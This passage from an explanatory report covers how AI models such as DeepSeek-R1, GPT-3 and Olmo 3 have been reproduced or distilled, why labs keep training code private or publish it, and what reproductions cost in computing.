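| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% |
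| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's result with a tenth of the data by concentrating on difficult problems. Training on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples beat DeepSeek's result from reinforcement learning alone. The examples only partly explain these results, because most of these groups began with a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, while DeepSeek began with the plain base model. Some of the datasets also contained questions from MATH-500, which makes scores on that test less trustworthy.

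A student model learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, so it learns behaviors such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake. It sometimes does better than its teacher on a narrow task. Hugging Face reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions to programming problems beat R1 on a set of very hard olympiad problems. Skywork-OR1 added reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model and reached 79.7% on AIME, almost exactly R1's score.

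The first step of Open-R1 didn't test DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1, because it needed only R1's answers and would have worked just as well if the account had been wrong. Outsiders can't tell from a distilled model which problems the teacher practised on, what settings its developers used or which experiments failed. Distillation also depends on someone having paid to train the teacher. Groups such as the DAPO team provided much better evidence about the method by repeating the reinforcement learning on a public base model, though a smaller one.

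### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek encouraged other developers to distill R1, which means training their own models on its outputs. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, and Google's terms have a similar rule for AlphaFold 3's predictions. In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would have saved DeepSeek time and computing power.

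During *Nature*'s review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other AI systems. Some indirect influence is therefore possible, but that is different from deliberately collecting a rival's answers. OpenAI had hidden o1's full chain of thought, so its customers could in any case have copied only the answers and summaries.

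Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications show that DeepSeek could have trained R1 as it described, but they don't prove that it did. Many of them started from Qwen models, which may have been trained on other models' outputs. Outsiders would need DeepSeek's training data to check its account, and the company had still not published that data when the *Nature* paper came out.

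## Olmo 3, reproduced with everything published

In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its Olmo 3 language models along with the data, code and records it had used to make them. Ten months later, a team at Google reported that it had trained the smaller model again, with different software on different chips. The team had help from Ai2 and plenty of computing power, so the problems it still had suggest how hard reproduction is when nobody withholds anything.

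### What Ai2 released

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, calls the release a "model flow", meaning everything needed to create and modify the model at each stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts: the text used in each stage and the larger collections it came from; the code for preparing data, training and testing; the settings; the training logs; and checkpoints from every stage.

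In the data code, readers can look up details that the Brown students had to guess when they copied GPT-2. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from the web archive Common Crawl. Filters for length, repetition, boilerplate and language left 38.7 billion. Removing exact duplicates cut that to 12.7 billion, and removing near-duplicates and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The filtering alone cost about $11,300 in rented computing.

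Ai2 trained the base models in three stages. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. The last stage taught the models to handle documents of up to 65,000 tokens. Ai2 then trained versions of these base models to reason and follow instructions.

The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most of that went to applying a method Ai2 had already developed on smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues report 7,700 tokens per second on each of 512 chips. At that speed, pre-training would take about 17 days and cost around $430,000.

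### Why Google chose this model

In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) wanted to test MaxText, Google's software for training language models on its TPU chips. They chose Olmo 3 because it was a modern model trained at a realistic scale and Ai2 had published everything about it. Ai2 had trained it with different software, PyTorch, on Nvidia chips, so if a MaxText run gave the same results, MaxText was probably handling the data and calculations correctly.

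The groups that copied GPT-3 or AlphaFold 3 wanted a model they couldn't otherwise have. Google's team could already download Olmo 3, and needed Ai2's records mainly to check its own results. Google also rents out TPUs, so it had a commercial interest in showing that they could match Nvidia's chips.

The team repeated pre-training and midtraining in full, which make up most of the base model's training. It has written instructions for the later stages but hasn't run them, so it hasn't reproduced the finished assistant.

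### What still needed translating and debugging

MaxText uses a different programming framework from Ai2's code, so the team had to rebuild the model in MaxText. Olmo 3 has some unusual features. For example, in three out of every four layers, a token can draw only on the 4,096 tokens before it.

To check the new version, the team converted Ai2's "step-0" checkpoint, the random weights the model had before any training. It fed the same text to both versions and compared their predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

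D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token x, and D is zero if the versions agree completely. The team got about 0.0015, which it considered normal for the same model in two frameworks. With 8,192 tokens of text, the longest input used in these stages, the versions agreed on the most likely next token 98.75% of the time. The remaining disagreements are probably harmless, because an untrained model gives many tokens almost equal probabilities, so a tiny difference can change which comes first.

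The data also needed a new loader. Its documentation, MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, warns that Ai2's files contain only raw numbers, although their names end in .npy, which normally indicates a file with a header describing its contents. The loader also has to let documents run across the boundaries between 8,192-token chunks, as Ai2's does.

Under another rule, the model learns nothing from a chunk in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeats too many times. The documentation sets the limit at 32 or more repetitions, while Amirkhanyan and colleagues write "more than 32" in symbols. The difference hardly matters for training, and anyone can check which limit is used in Ai2's code.

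The most serious problem was a bug in Google's data loader, which made the MaxText model appear to be doing better than Ai2's. Tests on text the model hadn't seen in training showed that it had only been memorising its training data. Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had also looked too good at first, because training text had leaked into his test. Ai2's files couldn't prevent this bug, but they gave the team a reliable result to compare with.

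### Keeping a long run on track

The team also faced hardware problems like those Meta's engineers had recorded in their OPT logbook. About 1.05 million steps into the planned 1.41 million, it lost three quarters of its chips. It continued on the rest, giving each chip more text per step to keep the total batch size the same, so the run didn't need new settings. Each chip worked at almost the same speed as before, so the run slowed roughly fourfold.

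A program that restarts after a failure must also resume at the right place in the data, or it will repeat some text and skip the rest. MaxText's loader calculates which chunk comes next from the step number and a fixed random seed. To test this, the team compared an interrupted run with an uninterrupted one and found a difference of 0.000 at every step after the restart. When a machine later failed during midtraining, the program repeated 127 steps and logged the same values again.

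Not every difference from Ai2's run was an accident. Both runs lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

Here η is the learning rate and p is the fraction of the schedule completed. Ai2 followed the first half of a curve designed for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half to reach 5.93 trillion. Google used a single curve. If it kept Ai2's highest and lowest rates, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, its learning rate after 2.5 trillion tokens would have been about 20% higher than Ai2's. The final results still matched, so the learning rate schedule evidently did not have to be identical.

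The team lists using the public data mix as its other simplification. This suggests that the public mix differs slightly from the one Ai2 used for the 7-billion-parameter model. But Ettinger and colleagues say they released the actual training tokens, so a small uncertainty remains despite the full release.

### Why two runs rarely match number for number

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. In this format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

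Training programs usually reduce such errors by adding up long sums in a more precise format, but they can't remove them entirely. Different chips and software split sums differently, which slightly changes the weights. The next step starts from those changed weights, so the two runs drift apart even with the same text and settings.

Developers can prevent this within one setup. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) describes training software from Stanford University that gives bit-for-bit identical results whenever someone repeats a run with the same configuration, even if the run stops and restarts. Google's 0.000 is a similar result, but it only shows agreement to the number of digits logged.

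An exact match between different programs takes more work. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* that a model's text-generating program and its training program can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical weights. To remove the difference on TPUs, they used low-level routines whose results don't depend on how many inputs the chip processes together.

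Amirkhanyan and colleagues looked for agreement with Ai2's run in held-out tests and in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. They didn't try to make the two runs identical. Ai2 had taken a similar approach with its first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), when it trained on both AMD and Nvidia chips and got nearly identical test results.

### How well the copy matched

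Google's training loss followed Ai2's published curve for all 5.93 trillion tokens and ended at the same level. The team reports that the models also matched on held-out measures after pre-training and after midtraining. The held-out results are stronger evidence, because the data-loader bug had already shown that training loss can be good for the wrong reason.

Starting from Ai2's random weights could have made a match easier, so the team also trained a model from its own random weights for about 50,000 steps. Its loss stayed close to Ai2's and was slightly lower. But this covered only 3.5% of the full run and the team looked only at training loss, so the test can't rule out a difference later on.

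Each side also had only one full run. To know whether a small remaining difference came from MaxText or from chance, someone would have to train the model several times with Ai2's own code, at around $430,000 a run.

The Google post names the Ai2 team among its authors, so the engineers could ask the people who had built the original. An outside group with the same files but no such help might have taken longer to find its mistakes, and it would also need hundreds of chips. Google's experience is therefore good evidence of how useful full information is to a well-equipped team, but much weaker evidence of whether a university could repeat the work.

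The available information also let the team try to improve on the original. In a separate test, it replaced the model's 32 attention heads, which let tokens exchange information, with 16 heads twice as wide. This suited the TPU better and made training 12.4% faster. The loss was the same over the 120 billion tokens tested, but the team kept Ai2's design for the reproduction.

### Smaller experiments with the same files

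Researchers with Nvidia chips can run Ai2's code directly. *Train Once, Answer All (2025)* describes a new training run of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model with about a billion parameters. The run started from the same random weights as the original and used the same batches of text, except where the researchers made changes for their experiments. It took 15 days on one machine with eight H100s, which costs about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour.

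This run was shorter than the original, at 210 billion tokens. The researchers followed Ai2's learning rate for the first 90,000 steps, then lowered it to zero over the last 10,000. Because almost everything else stayed the same, they could study the effects of their changes without first guessing Ai2's method.

Ai2 used its open data to investigate a problem with attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. Many groups had started from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose training data is private. If that data included the test questions, reinforcement learning might only be drawing out memorised answers. Ettinger and colleagues removed known test questions from their reinforcement-learning data, then trained Olmo 3 with random rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. Its scores stayed flat or fell, which suggests that it hadn't memorised the answers.

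With proper rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model came close to DAPO's mathematics results, although DAPO used a much larger model and about ten times as many training steps. Researchers can now study reinforcement learning on a model whose earlier training they can inspect.

### Other full releases and who pays for them

Only 4 of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford's AI Index came with open-source training code, but Olmo 3 wasn't the only full release that year. Ettinger and colleagues compared its base model with several others. The table gives the models' average scores and includes Qwen2.5 as an example of a model with open weights but private data.

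| Base model | Parameters | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin | 32 billion | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
| Gaperon | 24 billion | 20.7 | 19.4 | 56.2 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |

Ai2 had used these tests to guide its work on Olmo 3, which may have given the model an advantage. On four other tests that Ai2 held back until after the release, Olmo 3 beat Marin on all four but the larger K2-V2 on only one. English tests also don't measure everything the multilingual Apertus was built to do.

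Mozilla reports that a Swiss consortium trained Apertus, the country's national public model, on public supercomputers, much as BigScience had trained BLOOM in France. Marin began at Stanford University and depended partly on Google. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the project trained an 8-billion-parameter version on TPUs from the company's research programme, then trained the larger model by starting with a solid method and adjusting it during the run. Anyone repeating that run would need a record of those adjustments as well as the initial settings.

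Ai2 has both private and public funding. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in 2014, and its main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation created under his instructions. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also used computing from a US government laboratory, a national research programme and Microsoft. The US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million to an Ai2-led project to build fully open models for science, and Nvidia is adding $77 million. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the project's computing systems were starting to operate.

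Future funding is less certain. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that the Allen foundation is replacing its general annual funding with grants for specific proposals. GeekWire's sources expected the foundation to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo and the $152 million project, was among those who left for Microsoft.

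Ai2's board chair told GeekWire that the institute had full funding for its 2026 programmes and that the five-year project would continue. In October 2026 Ai2 released new training code designed for models with up to trillions of parameters. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) says Ai2 is using the code to develop the next generation of Olmo.

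## Why labs keep training code private, and why some publish it

Ai2 could publish everything about Olmo 3 partly because its funders pay for open research and it doesn't depend on selling access to the model. A company that sells its models has more to lose if competitors learn how it trained them. Companies also give other reasons for secrecy, but many still publish part of their work.

### Protecting a lead

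In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size, its settings and the mix of text it was trained on. In March 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed the company's secrecy mainly to competition, saying "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says …*). He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could do more harm.

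Google DeepMind had long published its research, but it too became more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab was holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers needed several approvals to publish. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, says three former DeepMind scientists described a reluctance to publish work that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini model look weaker than rival models. The new rules therefore seem to have protected Google's reputation as well as its methods. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

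Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built every GPT model on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher who told a newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

Researchers can still take credit for their work after a six-month embargo, but competitors may have found the same technique or a better one by then. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are only about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. The reported rules cover papers, and a lab that hesitates to describe a method is even less likely to publish the code for it.

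### What a lab loses by helping a rival

Economists studied this problem long before today's AI companies existed. Their standard example is Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, whose discoveries in the 1970s helped Apple, Microsoft and 3Com more than they helped Xerox. But the centre also produced the laser printer, which earned Xerox enough to pay for the research.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, describe the choice with a model of two competing firms. Only one of them does research, but both can use the results to develop products. The first firm should keep adding research until one more unit brings no further gain:

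(∂Π₀/∂d₁)(∂d₁/∂r₀) − d₀(∂φ/∂r₀) − γ = 0

Here r₀ is the amount of research the firm does, d₀ and d₁ are the amounts of innovation by the firm and its rival, Π₀ is the firm's profit from selling its products, φ is the firm's cost per unit of innovation, and γ is the price of a unit of research. The symbol ∂ stands for a small change, so ∂d₁/∂r₀ is how much more the rival innovates when the firm does slightly more research. The first term is usually negative, because the rival's new products reduce the firm's profit. The second is positive, because research makes the firm's own innovation cheaper.

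To test the idea, Arora and colleagues collected 800,000 scientific papers published by American companies from 1980 to 2015. They took a citation in a company's own patents as a sign that the company had used the research, and a citation in a competitor's patents as a sign that it had helped the competitor. Across 3,807 companies, investors valued a company's research more highly when the company used it and less highly when competitors did. Companies also published more research that they were likely to use themselves, and less that competitors were likely to use. Over the 35 years, citations by competitors grew faster than companies' citations of their own work.

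Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved cause and effect, and the companies they studied, manufacturers that held patents, differ from AI labs in many ways. They also measured research by counting papers, so a company that did just as much research but kept it secret would look the same in their data as one that had cut its research budget. This matters a great deal for AI labs, because a lab can avoid much of the loss in the first term by doing the research and not publishing it.

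A simpler calculation shows how quickly the stakes can change. The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that being ahead of its competitors earns a lab an extra $100 million a month, and that its training code would help the nearest competitor catch up half a month sooner:

loss from publishing = value of a month's lead × months the rival gains = $100 million × 0.5 = $50 million

Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI's code would have saved Meta close to half a month. His range of one to six weeks would put the loss between about $25 million and $150 million. If the lead were worth only $1 million a month, releasing the same code would cost the lab $500,000.

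A lab's lead ends when the first competitor catches up, so publishing code that saves a volunteer group two months does the lab no harm if a large company has already caught up. A lab that is behind its competitors has no lead to lose, so it loses much less by publishing.

### Misuse, copyright and in-house software

As with Imagen, fear of misuse is generally a better reason for withholding weights than for withholding training code. But the fear could be sincere. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier in 2022 that ethical concerns were the main reason Google kept its language models private and that all managers above her seemed genuinely worried. She said Google was wary of using generative models even in its own products, which is hard to explain by competition alone. Google has since built many products around Gemini without releasing its training code, so this worry can't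 fully explain its secrecy today.

Companies seldom mention copyright as a reason, but they have good cause to worry about it. Training code includes the programs that collect and filter the data, and these can reveal where the data came from. EleutherAI's openness about its dataset, the Pile, led to a complaint about pirated books. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI said only that the training data included public material, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies. Such secrecy makes a lawsuit harder to start, although a court can still order a company to disclose its data once a case begins.

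Labs sometimes argue that their code would be useless to outsiders because it depends on private infrastructure. Google Health made this argument in a 2020 dispute over an AI system that looks for breast cancer in X-ray images. Its researchers had reported in *Nature* that the system beat radiologists in some tests, but they didn't release the training code, which they said depended heavily on internal tools and hardware. The argument applies equally well to generative models, though this system wasn't one.

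Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, replied that the written description wasn't enough to repeat the work. Google had left out the learning rate for two of the system's three networks. It also hadn't given the settings for the random changes to the training images, which can affect the results considerably. They argued that even if the code wouldn't run elsewhere, Google could still publish it for people to read, along with a small artificial dataset to show how it worked.

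In a reply printed with the criticism, Google's researchers supplied the missing settings. They said that most of their work built on code Google had already released, and that much of the rest moved data and coordinated training across Google's computers and was "of scant scientific value" to outsiders. They withheld the finished model because regulators might treat it as a medical device, it could expose information about patients, and developing medical technology had to remain "a sustainable venture".

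Google was probably right that few outsiders could have run its code. But code that nobody else can run may still help people find mistakes or understand a result. Meta lost some of its early OPT experiments to a bug in this kind of code. The missing learning rates also suggest that the researchers couldn't easily tell which details outsiders would need.

### Publishing to attract researchers

Many scientists want to publish, and some will accept lower pay for the chance. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral positions and had several job offers. He compared the offers made to each person and found that companies that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. A simple comparison between companies would hide this difference, because companies that allow publishing tend to hire better scientists, who can command higher pay.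 The sample was small, but the result held when he left out university jobs.

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach later asked 1,400 junior life scientists what pay they would want for industry jobs with different publishing rules. Their answers varied widely. Many cared little about publishing, and some considered it a burden. A company could therefore keep its results secret without paying much extra, but it might have to hire weaker researchers, because more able scientists tended to care more about publishing. Some valued papers mainly as a way to get a better job later, so an employer that let them publish in return for lower pay might eventually have to raise their pay or lose them.

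Nobody has measured a similar discount for AI researchers. If there were one of 25%, a lab whose 500 researchers would otherwise earn $1 million each could save $125 million a year by letting them publish. In the earlier illustration, publishing the training code cost $50 million. But the lab could probably get most of the saving by allowing papers and keeping the code private, since researchers earn recognition mainly through papers. This may be one reason companies so often publish papers without code.

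Recent data on DeepMind fits the idea that secrecy drives researchers away, but doesn't prove it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it had a 49% share of hiring across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but three years later its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive.

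The same data also gives a strong reason to doubt that people left DeepMind mainly for the freedom to publish. Of those who left in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes the training code for its best models.

Current and former staff gave Nolan other explanations, including higher pay elsewhere, shares in companies that were about to go public, low morale and Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer complained that people had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Fortune (2026) reported in August that one of those products, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed two release dates that summer.

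The ratio of arrivals to departures would also fall if DeepMind hired fewer people, and its share of hiring would fall as newer companies grew. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. Zeki relied on public information, which doesn't show why anyone left. Isolating the effect of publication rules would require comparing offers made to the same researchers, as Stern did.

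### Credibility without code

A company that publishes how it got a result is easier to believe, and this helps it attract customers and investors as well as staff. But it can earn some of that trust while giving away very little. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict the performance of a large model before training it, so it fitted a curve to the results of smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

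L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. In the published chart, OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed the other models as fractions of it, so readers could see that the prediction had worked but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

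Conferences could make labs publish more, but their rules mostly leave the choice to authors. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors in a checklist whether they provide the code and data needed to reproduce their main results, but they may answer no. The guidelines say that releasing code may not be possible, and that reviewers shouldn't reject a paper just because the code is missing, unless code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

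NeurIPS gave a best paper award to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020 and an outstanding paper award to Google's Imagen paper in 2022, although neither company had released its training code. Company researchers could therefore win one of the field's highest honours without giving competitors their code.

Asking researchers to publish their code has some effect. After NeurIPS began doing so in 2019, the share of accepted papers that linked to code rose from about half to nearly three quarters. But most conference papers describe small experiments by university groups, who want others to use and cite their work. The same request has much less influence on a company with a valuable model.

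A strict rule requiring code might not help either. *Nature* normally required code but made an exception for AlphaFold 3. If conferences refused all papers without code, companies could announce their results on their own websites, as OpenAI did with Sora. Readers would then lose the paper too, including any details reviewers might have persuaded the company to add.

### Selling chips and catching up

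Some companies publish training code because it helps them sell something else. Nvidia released the code for Megatron, its software for training large language models, but not the weights of the model it had trained. People who used the code would probably need many Nvidia chips. If Nvidia had released the weights, some of those people could have skipped the training and bought fewer chips. Google has a similar interest in publishing MaxText for its TPUs.

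Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing the weights of its Llama models didn't hurt the company because its business wasn't selling access to AI. Meta didn't release Llama's training code, though the same argument would seem to apply to it. The code could have helped competitors build their own models instead of using Meta's, which the release of the weights encouraged them to do.

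A company that is behind has the most to gain from openness. According to Mozilla, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's general index on September 1, 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also looked at OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many different models. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. DeepSeek overtook Google in requests that month, ending Google's 51-week lead. These figures exaggerate the popularity of open models, because large customers of closed labs often buy from them directly. Still, it seems that a company without the best model can win users by releasing its weights.

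Reflection AI, a start-up founded by two former DeepMind researchers, followed this strategy in October 2026. It released the weights of Beam, its first large language model, with code for fine-tuning the model and tools for checking how fine-tuning affects its abilities and safety. Beam has about 500 billion parameters, and *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company trained it for two months on several thousand high-end chips.

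Most of what Reflection released helps people use or adapt Beam. The company wrote its own software to keep the main training run going after hardware failures and to return it to an earlier point after certain errors in the data. It promised to share some of what it had learned by contributing to open-source tools. Outsiders would need much more of this software to train a competitor to Beam than to fine-tune it.

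The European Union's AI Act encourages a similar kind of openness by excusing developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation otherwise required for regulators and customers. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but they don't have to publish the training code. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Even exempt developers must publish a summary of their training data, so they may still face questions about copyright.

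Selling chips is therefore the clearest commercial reason to publish training code. Companies can attract users and usually meet the European conditions by publishing only weights, which helps explain why open weights are much more common than full releases.

### Does expensive computing cause secrecy?

Companies often keep their most expensive models secret. The high costs may cause this secrecy, or companies may spend the most on models they expect to sell and keep those models secret because they are valuable.

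It is hard to separate the two using Epoch AI's database of notable models, which Stanford used to count missing training code. Training compute, revenue and secrecy have all increased since 2020, and the database's entry criteria leave out most cheap and obscure models. The most secretive companies, whose models matter most here, often don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it from indirect evidence or leave it blank.

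The table's compute figures for individual models are rough. Those for GPT-3, Apertus and Llama come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The gpt-oss figure is based on the 2.1 million hours on H100 chips that OpenAI reported, and assumes the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | API access |
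| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Weights |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6 × 10²⁴ | Weights, data and training code |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | Weights |

Training cost alone doesn't explain which models labs release. Training Llama 3.1 took more than a hundred times as much compute as training GPT-3, yet anyone could download the model. Apertus took about twenty times as much as GPT-3 and came with its training code, because a public consortium had built it to be open. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, even though it cost only roughly $43,000 to train.

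GPT-3 and gpt-oss are especially useful to compare because OpenAI made both. It used about ten times as much compute to train gpt-oss, the model it gave away. GPT-3 was the best language model of its time and OpenAI's main product. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it already had stronger models to sell, and it launched GPT-5 two days later. Commercial value explains the different release decisions much better than compute does, though OpenAI kept the training code private in both cases.

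The cost of compute probably still has an indirect effect on whether companies publish their code. A company that has spent $100 million on a model needs to earn the money back, which makes it more cautious about helping competitors. High costs can also make publishing safer because few people can afford to use the code, though those few include the company's main competitors.

### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

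In 2022, Cottier expected commercial pressure to make the leading labs more secretive, and other developers to respond by releasing their own models. Several of his forecasts run until late 2027, so any verdict on those is still provisional.

| Forecast | Cottier's confidence | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The top three language-model developers will be more closed, on average, than in 2022 | 70% | Correct so far |
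| Google will release fewer of its best language models | 65% | Correct so far |
| At least one developer within a year of the leaders will deliberately spread its capabilities | 70% | Correct so far |
| Groups without access will create enough demand for a richer developer to help them | 80% | Probably correct so far |
| After five years, this kind of openness will have declined substantially | Over 50% | Too early to judge |

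OpenAI's return to open weights with gpt-oss complicates the first forecast, because in that respect the company became more open than it had been in 2022. But gpt-oss wasn't its best model, and OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. Google similarly released weights for its smaller Gemma models but kept Gemini's private.

For the third forecast, Cottier suggested Meta as a developer that might keep up with the leaders and share its work. Meta did so for a while, but never again published anything as detailed as the OPT logbook. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were releasing models close to the best. Policies can also change back quickly. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that an unnamed major US lab had returned to open weights within the previous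 six weeks.

Cottier correctly expected labs to disclose less, but he underestimated how soon the leading ones would stop describing their methods. He had found that developers almost always published a model's design and hyperparameters, even when they withheld the code. He thought they had strong reasons to continue, because openness made their results more credible and helped them recruit good researchers. Only a few months later, OpenAI released its GPT-4 report without those details. After ChatGPT's success, it was clear how valuable a lead in language models could be, and that probably mattered more to OpenAI than credibility or recruitment.

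He also expected outsiders to keep pushing for openness mainly by reproducing the leaders' models, as EleutherAI and Meta had done with GPT-3. Many of the strongest open models since then have instead come from companies that developed their own designs. These companies offered an alternative to the closed models, but the leaders kept their training methods secret.

Cottier gave two reasons why openness might decline after 2027. The leaders could get so far ahead that nobody else could match them, or the developers of open models could decide that releasing them had become too dangerous. The first looks unlikely for now, because the gap is about four months. The second depends partly on governments. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

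## What a reproduction costs

The computing behind the main reproductions was worth from about $1,200 to $17 million. Each delay in the table runs from the announcement of the original model.

| Original | Reproduction | Published | Delay | Size against the original | Hardware | Stated cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Brown students' model | August 2019 | 6 months | Same | Google cloud machines | $50,000 |
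| DALL·E | DALL·E mini | July 2021 | 6 months | 1/27 | One TPU machine | $1,200 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 months | 1/9 | 96 A100s | – |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 months | Same | 992 A100s | $6 million |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 months | Same | 384 A100s | Over $3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DAPO | March 2025 | 2 months | 1/21 | – | – |
| Sora | Open-Sora 2.0 | March 2025 | 13 months | Unknown | Up to 224 H200s | $200,000 |
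| AlphaFold 3 | OpenFold3, first preview | October 2025 | Almost 18 months | Same general design | Donated computers | $17 million |
| Olmo 3 7B | Google's MaxText run | September 2026 | 10 months | Same | TPUs | – |

The amounts in the last column cover different things. The Brown students priced only their training run, while DALL·E mini's figure includes experiments. The OPT-175B figure is an estimate for the whole project from *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022). Open-Sora 2.0 started from an image generator that another company had paid to train, and most of OpenFold3's $17 million went into data. None of the amounts includes salaries.

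### From FLOPs to dollars

For a language model like GPT-3, the compute needed for training is roughly:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOPs, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

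To turn this into money, divide by the speed of the chips and multiply by the rental price:

chip-hours = C ÷ (operations per second on each chip × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

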